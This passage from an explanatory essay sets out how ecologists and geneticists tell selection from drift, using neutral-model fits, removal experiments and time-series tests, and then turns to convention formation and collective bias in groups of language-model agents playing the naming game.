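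A test is stricter if the model's parameters come from separate data. O'Dwyer and Cornell (2017), in *Cross-scale neutral ecology and the maintenance of biodiversity*, used a neutral model that tracks where trees stand and how far their seeds travel. They took its parameters from an earlier study of 34 one-hectare plots in Panama, up to about 50 kilometres apart. The study measured how often two trees a given distance apart belonged to the same species. Those measurements implied a typical dispersal distance of around 40 metres, similar to estimates from seed traps, and about five new species per 100 million births.

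With these values, the model predicted only about half as many species as the Barro Colorado plot contained, and about one-twentieth as many species with just one tree. Neutral theory had matched this forest very well, but it no longer did once the researchers could not adjust the parameters to fit.

The failure doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The model assumed a spread of dispersal distances in which very long journeys are extremely rare. If a few seeds travel much further, more rare species might reach the plot even without niche differences. O'Dwyer and Cornell think processes that favour rare species are probably important, but they did not test any specific one.

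Another way to limit a model's freedom is to make it match several patterns at once. *Moving beyond abundance distributions* (May, Huth and Wiegand, 2015) compared a spatial neutral model with six patterns from the same plot, including the death rate, the number of species and how species composition changes with distance. The model could match any one pattern alone and up to five together. Matching a single pattern is weak evidence for the model, because the parameters that match it may be wrong for another.

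How well a neutral model describes the forest on Barro Colorado Island is still disputed. *What's really happening on the Barro Colorado Island 50 ha forest plot?*, by Alroy, fitted four models to each one-hectare section of the plot and used them to predict species' abundances in neighbouring sections. Alroy's own model, which gives each species a different underlying abundance, clearly outperformed the neutral model in 141 of 172 comparisons and never clearly lost to it. The neutral and lognormal models performed almost equally at the median.

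Alroy suggests that species' traits determine the underlying abundances, which would mean there is selection. Better predictions don't establish this, because a species could also supply more young trees to every section by being common in the surrounding region, and it might have become common there by drift.

### Different processes, the same curve

Several kinds of selection can produce abundances like those of a neutral community. In *Density dependence explains tree species abundance and diversity in tropical forests* (2005), Volkov, Banavar and colleagues, again including neutral theory's founder, Hubbell, extended the neutral framework to give rare species an advantage. They could then calculate how large that advantage would have to be to explain a given set of abundances. In their model, every species benefits in the same way when it is rare, but at any moment selection favours some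 species over others.

Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala also argued in 2005 that communities with niches could look neutral. Chisholm and Pacala (2010), in *Niche and neutral models predict asymptotically equivalent species abundance distributions*, proved this for one type of community, in which species compete only within their own niche and all species in a niche are equal. As diversity increased, the abundances approached the form that the neutral model predicts.

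The sampling formula shows how this happens. Suppose a community has five niches of equal size, each with a fifth of the individuals and a fifth of the original θ:

| Sample | Model | Expected species | Species with one individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 individuals, θ = 5 | Neutral | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 100 individuals, θ = 5 | Five niches | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 individuals, θ = 50 | Neutral | 265.7 | 49.8 |
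| 10,000 individuals, θ = 50 | Five niches | 267.7 | 49.8 |

In the small sample, each niche holds 20 individuals, so no species can exceed 20 if there are niches. The neutral model has no such limit, and on average one species exceeds 20. In the large sample, each niche holds 2,000 individuals. A neutral species almost never becomes that common, so the limit hardly matters and the two models give nearly the same abundances, even if selection is so strong that a species cannot live outside its own niche.

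Chisholm and Pacala concluded that neutral processes determine abundances in highly diverse communities even when niches are strong. They also stated that researchers can't use neutral theory to infer that niches are absent. A reply, *Independent species in independent niches behave neutrally*, disputes the first conclusion. In its model, species don't interact, and the neutral pattern appears at every level of diversity. At high diversity, this model is equivalent to Chisholm and Pacala's, so the reply attributes their result to the species' independence. This is a better explanation because it also shows why the limits on each niche stop mattering.

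The log-series also follows from an assumption that seems the opposite of neutrality. *The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity* derives it by ignoring all ecological similarities between species, rather than all differences. According to *Invariance in ecological pattern* (2019), the neutral curve for local communities is nearly identical, for realistic parameter values, to a general statistical curve that combines the gamma and lognormal distributions.

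A model with competition can also fit the species abundances in the Barro Colorado forest. *Species diversity rises exponentially with the number of available resources* describes a model in which species compete through several traits, and it matched the abundances almost as well as neutral theory did. The competition model was also partly adjusted to the data, because its developers chose the smallest version that could produce about 200 species, roughly the number in the forest.

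Abundances can sometimes help distinguish niche communities from neutral ones. Chisholm and Pacala's niches did not overlap, whereas real species often share some resources but not others. The 2011 conference abstract *Species abundance distribution and its scaling in trait space* reports larger differences between niche and neutral communities when niches overlap. According to the abstract, however, local complications can also change the abundances in a neutral community, so an unusual abundance curve is not a reliable sign of niches.

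In *A niche for neutrality* (2007), Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine wrote that ecologists recognised that abundance patterns would not settle the controversy. They proposed asking separately how similar species are in overall fitness and how strongly their niches stabilise the community. Niches stabilise a community when they help species recover after becoming rare. Two species might be equally fit overall but stay together because they use different resources. Neutrality is the special case in which species are equally fit and nothing stabilises the community.

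### A useful first approximation

Neutral theory can be useful without being exactly true. Its defenders, including the ecologist James Rosindell, treat it as a first approximation that shows how much a few simple processes can explain. Researchers can then add other processes where it fails. Bausman reports that Rosindell and colleagues later allowed small differences in fitness between species, because the strictly neutral model predicted too many species. O'Dwyer and Cornell likewise use neutrality as a first approximation when they measure how much of the forest's diversity it leaves unexplained.

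This defence is reasonable, particularly for communities with hundreds of species, where nobody could measure every interaction. *Neutral theory and community ecology* (Chave, 2004) calls niche and neutral theories complementary for a similar reason. Niche theories mostly deal with a few species that interact by fixed rules, while neutral theory deals with many rare species whose fate depends heavily on chance. But an approximation can predict abundances well and still predict poorly what would happen if someone removed a species or changed the soil.

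Bausman argues that the dispute is better understood as between two research programmes, each with its own theories, methods and places of study. Hubbell's programme developed around the forest on Barro Colorado Island, where researchers can map and count trees but cannot easily rearrange them. His former student David Tilman worked mainly at Cedar Creek, a grassland reserve in Minnesota, where researchers can change the nutrients and species in small plots. Hubbell began with drift, migration and the origin of species, while Tilman began with competition for resources. In Bausman's view, each started with the processes that were easiest to measure where he worked.

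Both sides accept that all these processes occur but disagree over how much each matters. Each side uses its own model as a baseline, attributes whatever that model explains to the processes in it, and attributes the rest to something else. This works badly when both models fit, because a neutralist will attribute to drift the same abundances that a competition theorist attributes to competition, even if both calculate correctly.

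Even evidence other than abundance data can fit both programmes. Hubbell and Robin Foster reported in 1986 that the roughly 300 tree species on Barro Colorado Island fell into only 12 guilds. They argued that competition should have produced many more ways of life, and Bausman takes the small number as evidence that neutrality is approximately true there. But 12 guilds of nearly equal species also resemble the community that Chisholm and Pacala studied, where strong niche differences separate the groups and drift occurs within them. Ecologists would have to follow births and deaths over time, or change the conditions in an experiment, to find out how much the differences between guilds matter.

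## What evidence separates selection from drift better than a snapshot?

Selection and drift can produce the same snapshot, such as a table of which species live on which islands or a count of the trees in a forest. But a community under selection often responds differently when someone disturbs it, and changes differently over time, than one under drift. Ecologists and geneticists have therefore turned to experiments and time series. Where they have only a snapshot, they have looked for a better baseline to compare it with.

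### Removing the dominant mussel

A neutral model's fit to a community's abundances is weak evidence of drift, partly because researchers can adjust the model's parameters. *Species abundance dynamics under neutral assumptions* (Mutshinda, O'Hara and Woiwod, 2008) repeats another objection, from the ecologist Timothy Wootton, that the observed and predicted curves must both slope downwards whatever the cause, because ecologists rank the species in each from most common to rarest.

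Wootton tried a stricter test on a rocky shore in Washington State, where mussels, barnacles and algae compete for space. *A long-term series of species occupying fixed points* (Wootton, 2022) describes records of which species occupied each fixed point on the rock. In some plots he removed the dominant California mussel to imitate its local extinction, and left other plots alone for comparison.

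In his 2005 test, Wootton estimated the neutral model's parameters from field data on how the community changed, then used the model to predict the effect of removing the mussel. The data used to estimate the parameters were therefore separate from the data used to test the model, as Gotelli and McGill require for a direct test of a neutral model.

Under neutrality, all species are equivalent, so if the mussel is removed, the remaining species should on average divide its space in proportion to what they already hold. Suppose the mussel covers 60% of the rock and three other species cover 20%, 10% and 10%. Without the mussel, they should cover about 50%, 25% and 25%. If one of the rarer species is a fast coloniser that mussels normally smother, it will cover much more than 25%.

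Wootton found that the neutral model matched a snapshot of abundances on the undisturbed shore but predicted the results of the removal experiment poorly.

A neutral model can fail even if species are equivalent, because another of its assumptions may be wrong. But a second model Wootton built suggests that his neutral model failed because it left out differences between species. This model, a Markov chain, gives each species its own probability of replacing each of the others at a point on the rock. It accurately predicted the effects of removing two mussel species. It had many more parameters than the neutral model (ten species would need 90), but Wootton estimated them without using the removal experiments, so he could not have tuned them to the results.

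Even models that allow species to differ don't always succeed. Tuck (2018) fitted models to communities of annual plants on sand dunes. The models passed the standard checks and gave plausible estimates of competition, but an experiment that removed competitors showed that the models underpredicted the response by at least 50%. Tuck's explanation is that competition already confines each species to the places where it competes best, so strong competitors seldom grow side by side. A model fitted to the plants as they stand will therefore underestimate how much they affect one another, which is another example of the Narcissus effect.

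### Removing the effect of niches

Removing a species from a community shows that the species matters, but not whether niches let the community's species coexist. In *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009) tried to remove the effect of niches while leaving all the species in place.

The study used annual plants in California that look fairly similar but differ in how deeply they root and how late in the year they grow. If deep-rooted plants become common, they use up the deep water, which gives shallow-rooted plants an advantage. Niches therefore help a species when it is rare and hold it back when it is common.

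The experiment used 110 circular plots, according to Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity*. In ten of them, Levine and HilleRisLambers sowed ten species in equal amounts by seed mass and let the community develop naturally. They also used field measurements to calculate how fast each species would grow if rarity brought no benefit. These rates differed between species by several orders of magnitude. With even a tenfold difference, two equally common species would shift to 91% and 9% after one generation, and to 99% and 1% after two.

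Levine and HilleRisLambers then imposed the calculated growth rates on real plots for two generations. Researchers can do this with annual plants by controlling how many seeds of each species start the next generation. Shannon diversity, which rises with the number of species and with how evenly individuals are divided among them, ended up a third lower in these plots than in the natural ones.

The fall in diversity is not fully independent evidence, because imposing very unequal growth rates reduces diversity anyway. The size of the fall is therefore only as reliable as the calculation behind it. Levine told Pacific Standard that about 10% of his colleagues did not believe the result, and that using a model to eliminate all niche differences seemed "a little bit too good to be true".

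Another part of the experiment avoids this weakness. When Levine and HilleRisLambers changed the species' relative abundances, species grew faster when they were rare, as niche theory predicts. Under neutrality, rarity would not affect a species' average growth. A species that was simply better than the rest would have an advantage whether it was rare or common.

*The dimensionality of plant–plant competition* estimates how many independent differences between species are needed to explain competition within 12 plant communities around the world. It finds far fewer differences than species, which suggests that not every species has a niche of its own. Changes in the local environment increased the number of differences needed, because they altered which species competed well.

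### Experiments that favour drift

Experiments can also support drift. Vellend, Srivastava and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the relative importance of neutral stochasticity in ecological communities*, describe two cases they find compelling. In one, Siepielski and colleagues mixed the larvae of two damselfly species in different proportions. Individuals did worse when there were more larvae in total, but the species of their neighbours made no detectable difference. The species' relative abundances in real lakes were also unrelated to environmental conditions.

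The researchers treated a failure to find a difference as support for neutrality, so the strength of this evidence depends on the experiment's power to detect one. Small advantages are very hard to exclude. If 50% of one species survived and 50.5% of the other, an experiment would need nearly 160,000 animals of each species to detect the difference with 80% power. In a large population, an advantage of that size could still decide which species takes over.

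In the other case, researchers repeated the same contest between two species of flour beetle, and at certain temperatures and humidities either species could win. Drift explains this well if the beetles are evenly matched. But a species that gets ahead by luck may then gain a real advantage from being common, in which case selection would complete a win that began by chance.

Vellend and colleagues propose a design that helps to separate these explanations. Researchers let species colonise empty habitats in several different orders, and repeat each order in several identical habitats:

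| Main process | Habitats with the same order of arrival | Habitats with different orders of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Selection towards one outcome | End up alike | End up alike |
| Selection that favours whoever is established | End up alike | End up very different |
| Drift | Drift apart | Differ, but less sharply than under selection for the established |

They also suggest moving individuals between the finished communities. Heavy movement should undo differences caused by drift but have little effect where selection keeps each community in its own stable state.

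### Checking snapshots against known interactions

Experiments also let researchers measure how often inferences from snapshots are wrong. Freilich, Wieters and colleagues (2018), in *Species co-occurrence networks*, did this on the rocky coast of central Chile, where decades of observation and experiment had shown which species eat, compete with or help one another. Using records of species in 3,847 half-metre squares at 49 sites, they tried to recover the known interactions from patterns of co-occurrence.

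Their main method linked two species if their presence was significantly correlated, positively or negatively. A second method linked them if they shared squares more or less often than chance would predict, as in a null model test. Neither worked:

| Method | Interacting pairs linked | Non-interacting pairs wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Departure from chance | 69.2% | 71.7% |

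Both methods linked non-interacting pairs slightly more often than interacting ones, so picking pairs at random would have done as well. The second method found more of the real interactions only because it linked more pairs of every kind.

The correlations detected 77.4% of the cases where one species helps another without being eaten, such as by providing a place to live. They detected only 46.7% of harmful interactions other than feeding, a group that includes competition, and 44.4% of feeding relationships. When a predator and its prey were correlated, the correlation was usually positive, probably because predators were found where there was food. A researcher who read a positive correlation as cooperation would have mistaken predation for cooperation in these pairs.

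More data did not solve the problem. For species that occurred in at least 1,000 squares, the method correctly found no link between species in only 20–30% of non-interacting pairs. With a large sample, the method can detect even a slight tendency for two species to prefer the same height on the shore, and it then reports this as an interaction.

The known network may be incomplete, so some of the apparent errors could be real but unrecorded interactions. Freilich and colleagues also note that one-sided interactions might account for 614 of the 2,888 false links, which would still leave more than 2,200.

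Barner, Coblentz and colleagues (2018) compared observational and experimental estimates of species interactions other than feeding. As their title, *Fundamental contradictions among observational and experimental estimates of non‐trophic species interactions*, indicates, they found that the two conflict. Armitage (2019) warns that common methods of inferring processes from patterns give erroneous results for microbes, where researchers often rely on null models because they can't manipulate the interactions directly.

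### Following a variant over time

When an experiment is impossible, a series of observations over time can still reveal more than a single snapshot. Genetic tests that use a single point in time usually look for traces that selection leaves in the DNA around a favoured variant, and they have to account for the population's history. *Quantifying Selection with Pool-Seq Time Series Data* explains that samples from several dates may let researchers detect selection from changes in the variant's own frequency.

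The frequency increment test, which Feder and colleagues proposed in 2013, is a simple way to do this. It uses the fact that drift is equally likely to push a variant up or down, whereas steady selection pushes it one way. The raw changes aren't directly comparable, because drift moves a variant further when it is at 50% than when it is nearly absent or nearly universal, and further over a long interval than a short one. The test therefore rescales each change:

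Y = (v′ − v) / √(2v(1 − v)t)

Here v is the earlier frequency, v′ is the later one and t is the time between them. Under drift in a population of constant size, the rescaled changes approximately follow a bell curve centred on zero. Under selection, the centre moves away from zero, according to *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*. A standard t-test checks whether the average rescaled change differs from zero by more than its uncertainty.

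In an invented example, a new past-tense form of a verb spreads over ten years:

| Year | Share using the new form | Change | Rescaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | | |
| 2 | 30% | +10 points | 0.177 |
| 3 | 24% | −6 | −0.093 |
| 4 | 36% | +12 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 30% | −6 | −0.088 |
| 6 | 42% | +12 | 0.185 |
| 7 | 36% | −6 | −0.086 |
| 8 | 48% | +12 | 0.177 |
| 9 | 42% | −6 | −0.085 |
| 10 | 54% | +12 | 0.172 |

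The first rescaled change is 0.10 / √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1), or 0.177. The nine values average 0.062, with a standard deviation of 0.142. Dividing the average by its standard error, 0.142/√9, gives t = 1.3, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.23. The test does not reject drift, even though the new form rose from 20% to 54%.

#### How the verdict depends on the bins

Suppose a linguist instead groups the years in pairs, perhaps because each year has few texts. The shares are then 25%, 30%, 36%, 42% and 48%, and the four rescaled changes are 0.058, 0.065, 0.063 and 0.061. Their average is still about 0.062, but they hardly vary, so t rises to 38 and the p-value falls to about 0.004%, which is overwhelming evidence of selection from the same texts.

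There are reasons both to pair the years and to keep them separate. If each year's figure came from 100 texts, counting error alone would typically be four or five percentage points, enough to explain most of the zigzag. Averaging neighbouring years in pairs removes much of that error. But in a series that only drifts, it also creates a correlation of about 1/6 between successive changes, which the t-test assumes are uncorrelated. Wide bins also leave few changes to test.

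This problem affected a prominent use of the test, in which Newberry and colleagues (2017) studied changes in English grammar, including the past tenses of 36 verbs. They rejected drift for only six verbs, and in four of the six the irregular form was gaining, as when "dove" replaced "dived". With 36 tests at the 5% threshold, drift alone would produce about two rejections on average. If the tests are independent, it would produce six or more less than 1% of the time. Selection therefore probably affected some of the verbs, but one or two of the six could easily be false positives.

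Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020. They confirmed that drift can explain many of the changes, but found that the result for an individual word could depend on how they divided the texts into periods. They advised caution about conclusions from a single series, because there are many reasonable ways to choose the periods. As with the choice of null model, the remedy is to fix the periods in advance or report results for every plausible length.

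#### Sudden changes and varying population size

The test can also miss a sudden takeover. If a behaviour's share goes from 20% to 22%, 21%, 60%, 90% and 91%, the p-value is 17%. The test has no separate measure of drift's strength, so it estimates it from how much the changes vary. Two large jumps among three tiny changes look like strong drift in a small population. Someone who knew the population had hundreds of members could rule that out, as with the rush to join the July attack.

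In *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, Nishino (2013) points out that the test is unbiased only if the population size is constant and the frequencies contain no sampling error. To handle changing population sizes, Nishino follows independent sites elsewhere in the genome over the same period. Drift is stronger across the whole genome when the population shrinks, so these reference sites show how much change to expect from drift in each interval. With enough of them, the new test had more power than the original, though it still needs accurate frequencies.

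Even a good test needs selection to be strong relative to drift. *Inference of Selection from Genetic Time Series* reports that its method had substantial power in a wide range of simulations when population size multiplied by the selective advantage exceeded 10. By that rule, the advantage must exceed about 0.1% in a population of 10,000 and about 33% in a population of 30.

#### Too much change, or too little

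Drift also limits how far frequencies should move, so a time series can be evidence against drift even if it shows no trend. Mutshinda and colleagues used this limit to test neutral theory on British moths caught in three light traps, each run for between 26 and 40 years. In a neutral community of J individuals, the share C of a species should fluctuate from year to year with a variance of about C(1 − C)/J. If a species averages 10% of the moths and its share typically varies by three percentage points, this formula implies a community of only about 100 moths, but one trap caught over 5,000 in an average year.

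The real series had the same problem. The communities would have had to be impossibly small to fluctuate so much by drift alone. They probably fluctuated this much because good and bad years differ between species, which is selection even if no species has a lasting advantage. The frequency increment test could miss this kind of selection, because gains and losses that cancel out leave an average change near zero.

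*Beyond Neutrality* (Gewin, 2006) reports Brian McGill's finding from fossils that mammal communities changed less over the past million years than neutral theory predicts. This suggests that something kept returning them to a similar state.

The answer can also depend on how far apart the observations are. Benedetti-Cecchi, Bertocci and colleagues (2008), in *Neutrality and the Response of Rare Species to Environmental Variance*, followed algae and invertebrates on a rocky shore for 16 years. The gradual loss of similarity was consistent with drift over periods longer than two years, but not over periods of 3 to 24 months when the measure of similarity was sensitive to rare species. Surveys done only every few years would have missed this departure from drift.

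### Better baselines in genetics

Geneticists often have DNA from only one date. The simplest neutral model for such data assumes that there is no selection, that the population has kept a constant size, and that it has not split into separate groups. As *Applications in the search for genomic selection signatures in fish* explains, a departure from this model could be a sign of selection, but it could equally mean that one of the other assumptions is false.

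#### A comparison within the same gene

In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman avoided much of this problem by taking the baseline from the gene under study. Some DNA changes alter the protein that a gene produces, and McDonald and Kreitman assumed that the changes that don't are neutral. Both kinds occur side by side in the same gene, so they share the same population history.

They counted each kind in a gene that helps fruit flies process alcohol, and separated fixed differences between species from variants that still differed within a species:

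| | Alters the protein | Leaves it unaltered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between species | 7 | 17 | 0.41 |
| Variants within species | 2 | 42 | 0.05 |

If only drift decided which variants became fixed, the two ratios should be about equal, and we would expect about 0.8 altering differences alongside the 17 unaltering ones. There were seven altering differences (p = 0.7% by an exact test). Selection for useful changes explains the excess. A useful variant spreads quickly, so researchers seldom catch it while it still varies within a species, but it adds to the fixed differences.

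Population history can still bias this test. Drift can fix slightly harmful protein changes in a small population, while selection tends to eliminate them in a large one. If the flies' ancestors were once few and later became numerous, the table could show the same excess without any useful changes, because the shared baseline only corrects for factors that affect both kinds of change equally.

#### The Lewontin–Krakauer test

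An earlier test, proposed by Richard Lewontin and Jesse Krakauer in 1973, failed because it ignored population history. They reasoned that drift should separate populations by a similar amount at every place in the genome, since all places share the same history. Selection acts on particular genes, so it should make some places differ unusually much or unusually little between populations.

They measured the differences with an index, F, which is 0 if all populations have the same variant frequencies and 1 if each population has only one variant. For n independent populations, they expected the variance of F across the genome to be at most about

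2F̄² / (n − 1)

where F̄ is the average. A larger variance would be evidence of selection.

Critics soon pointed out that real populations are rarely independent. Suppose F̄ is 0.1 and a researcher samples ten populations. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.047. But if five of the populations recently split from one ancestor and five from another, the ten behave more like two. With n = 2, the standard deviation is 0.14, three times as large. If the researcher uses the smaller figure, many places in the genome that changed only by drift will look like targets of selection. Counting agents derived from two models as ten independent samples would be the same error.

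#### Building in what is already known

Geneticists have since added much more to the baseline. In *Recommendations for improving statistical inference in population genomics* (2022), Johri and colleagues advise researchers to start with processes that are certain or very likely to be at work, including mutation, the reshuffling of DNA between generations, changes in population size and the constant removal of harmful mutations. They say researchers should claim that a beneficial variant has spread only if this baseline can't explain the data. They also recommend simulating data to check whether the method used could tell the two explanations apart.

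This baseline includes selection against harmful mutations, so it is not neutral. It leaves out only the kind of selection the researcher wants to test for. It makes sense to include selection against harmful mutations because removing one also removes the harmless variants next to it, and the resulting loss of variation can look like the trace of a beneficial variant.

However, a fuller baseline can hide real effects. The spread of a beneficial variant reduces the variation around it, as a fall in population size would. A researcher who estimates the population's history from that stretch of DNA may therefore conclude that the population once shrank, and the evidence for selection will then match what the baseline predicts without selection. Estimating the history from DNA far from any gene reduces this risk, but species with compact genomes have little such DNA.

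## What does drift produce in a population of language models?

Johri and colleagues advised geneticists to work out what ordinary processes produce before looking for selection. For AI agents, that means finding out how often and how quickly they come to behave alike when no behaviour is better than another. When researchers let agents choose between options that differ only in name, the agents usually come to agree, even without a leader. Drift is only part of the reason, because language models often have slight preferences, which a large group can amplify until they determine the outcome every time.

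### The naming game

In the naming game, pairs of agents repeatedly try to pick the same name for something. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of a language model play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own score, but no information that it belongs to a group.

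The groups came to agree on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many interactions as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet. No agent led the others, and none had any incentive to make the whole group agree.

A letter that many agents already use is more likely to produce a match, and agents tend to keep a letter that has matched. A letter that gets ahead by luck therefore gains a real advantage. This looks like drift because all the letters carry the same reward. The same may have happened in the flour beetle contests.

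### A bias that the first answer hides

If the letters were truly equivalent, each would win equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with only two letters, Q and M. They first asked single agents with no memory to choose, thousands of times, and found no significant preference. They then ran 40 groups of each model. The last column below gives the chance of a split at least that uneven if both letters were equally likely to win:

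| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Groups settling on Q | Chance under equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 0 | Below 0.001% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 0 | Below 0.001% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 4 | Below 0.001% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 | 8% |

Chance could explain the result for Claude, but not for the Llama models. The pair of options matters too. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won 24 times out of 40, which chance could easily produce (p = 27%). But X beat Y all 40 times, as did "Alice" against "Bob".

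The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch, but by the third interaction they treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose M 55% of the time. An unbiased agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, would therefore choose Q 55% of the time, but the Llama agent with that history chose M 85% of the time.

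Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased even when its members are not. This is true only if bias means a preference in the first choice. Each agent also responds unevenly to history, which a researcher can measure by showing a single agent invented histories. A solo baseline that records only first answers would miss this, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the bias arises only through contact between agents.

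### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg objected that the program makes agents keep the name on which they last matched, so later agreement on that name is trivial. Their more serious objection was that the models' training data may have described such games, in which case the agents' agreement may only reproduce published findings.

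Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argued that keeping a successful name is a standard part of the game and treats all names alike, so it can't explain why one name wins more often. To address the second objection, they asked each model whether it was facing one player or a population, and every model tested said one player. If agents had followed the textbook advice for two players and kept the first name that succeeded, different pairs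 would have settled on different names and the group would never have agreed.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. Agents could have learned from their training data to keep what works and to follow their partner when something doesn't. That rule is flexible enough to bring a whole group into agreement, even if no agent knows the group exists.

The reply is much stronger on bias. Textbooks treat the options in a coordination game as interchangeable, so knowing the game gives no reason to prefer M to Q. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started in complete agreement on Q abandoned it for M without outside pressure. Knowing the game doesn't explain this either, because the textbook strategy is to stay with a convention that works.

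Data leakage may therefore still explain why agents agree, but it is a poor explanation for which name they agree on. It also makes results from such experiments harder to generalise to ordinary work. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) asked six models to infer the purpose of 576 simulation studies from their instructions, and the models were correct in 65.2% of cases. Agents that recognise an experiment on agreement may agree more readily than agents doing ordinary work.

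### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger groups by replacing live agents with a table of their responses. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word after each history, then simulated groups by drawing choices from the table. The simulations closely matched groups of live agents. This confirms that single agents' answers can predict what a group will do, as long as the answers cover every history.

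Four models were tested on 11 pairs of words, and outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When simulated GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of the time in four groups of increasing size. The group size at which one word always won varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while Qwen needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White".

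As in the Moran process, chance matters most in small groups, where a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome. Even when bias decides it, a group may not settle on the word a single agent would choose first. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although the models' first choices were nearly identical. Both words earned the same points, so a difference in reward can't explain these results.

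### Tanaka's neutral model

The original naming game rewards agents for matching, so it can't show what drift does alone. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the rewards and built a neutral model of what remains. It has N agents and K possible labels for one object. Each agent has a belief, x, which is a list of the probabilities with which it would use each label. At the start, every label has probability 1/K. Each interaction has three steps:

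1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker draws a label at random from its belief and sends it. The message, y, is a list with a 1 for that label and 0 for the others.
3. The listener moves part of the way towards the message. Its new belief is (1 − α)x + αy, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one message affects it.

Suppose there are eight agents, the labels are Dog and Cat, and α is 0.2. The first speaker is equally likely to send either label. If it sends Dog, the listener's probability of using Dog rises from 50% to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. When this listener later speaks, it is more likely to send Dog, so the first speaker's random choice can make other agents more likely to use Dog too.

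A speaker whose belief is split 50/50 between two labels must still send one of them, and that message shifts the listener's belief. If the speaker could send its whole belief instead, the listener would stay at 50% and nothing would ever change. Neither label has an advantage, since the first message could equally well have been Cat. But nothing pulls the group back once it has moved, so chance steps can add up to agreement. This process is drift, and the group is equally likely to settle on any of the K labels.

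#### How fast drift works

Tanaka measures agreement by averaging the agents' beliefs, squaring each label's average probability and adding the squares. This number, U, is 1/K when the labels are evenly balanced and 1 when all agents are certain of the same label. At the even start, one interaction raises U on average by

α²(1 − 1/K) / (mN²)

where m is the number of labels in each message. In the example, m = 1 and the formula gives 0.04 × 0.5 / 64, or about 0.0003. We can check this directly. After the first message, one agent has a belief of 60% and seven have 50%, so the average is 51.25% for one label and 48.75% for the other. The squares add up to 0.5003, compared with 0.5 before.

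The formula contains N² because one listener contributes only 1/N of the average, and U depends on the square of the change. Longer messages weaken drift because a speaker that draws several labels conveys its belief more accurately. Drift also slows as agents become more certain, since their messages become less random.

Under drift, a population takes on the order of mN²/α² interactions to reach consensus. With α = 0.2, that is about 1,600 interactions (200 rounds) for eight agents and 16 million interactions (20,000 rounds) for 800. Quick agreement in a large group, such as the rush to join the July attack, is therefore a reason to doubt that drift alone produced it.

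The same comparison casts doubt on drift as the explanation for the results of the original naming game. Under Tanaka's model, 200 agents should need about eight times as many rounds as 24, but Flint Ashery and colleagues found that larger groups needed about the same number as smaller ones. This fits a systematic push towards whichever letter is ahead much better than it fits random copying.

#### Tests on real models

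Tanaka tested the predictions on groups of 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three meaningless five-character labels, remembered the last ten labels they had received, and earned no points. In both models, early agreement grew more slowly in larger groups, with a rate close to the predicted 1/N² scaling, where N is the number of agents. The number of interactions needed for consensus rose roughly with N². A separate test on groups of four GPT-4o agents found that putting more labels in each message weakened early drift about as much as predicted.

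This is good evidence for drift, because a steady push towards one label would make the number of interactions grow more nearly in proportion to N. This test is also stricter than a typical fit of Hubbell's model to a forest. Tanaka chose α to fit the data, but used the same value for every group size.

The experiment had only five runs for each model and group size. Each run stopped after 30 rounds, and the consensus times include only runs that had reached consensus by then. Slow runs were probably more common in large groups, so leaving them out may have made large groups seem to reach consensus faster than they did.

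Tanaka also compared groups of 8 and 800 GPT-4o agents, this time using the ordinary words Dog and Cat. The winner varied from run to run in the groups of 8, but Cat won consistently in the groups of 800, where even a slight preference for one word was enough to decide the outcome.

### When a tiny bias decides the outcome

We can calculate when bias starts to outweigh drift. Suppose there are two labels, and every speaker slightly favours one of them, which multiplies the odds of sending it by e^h. If h = 0.01, an agent with an even belief sends the favoured label 50.25% of the time instead of 50%. From an even start, Tanaka's formula for the chance that this label wins is approximately

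1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α))

Larger groups and longer messages reduce the effect of chance, so they help the favoured label. A larger α makes agents react more strongly to each random message, which helps chance. With m = 1, α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, the results are:

| Agents | Chance that the favoured label wins | Independent runs needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | About 200 |
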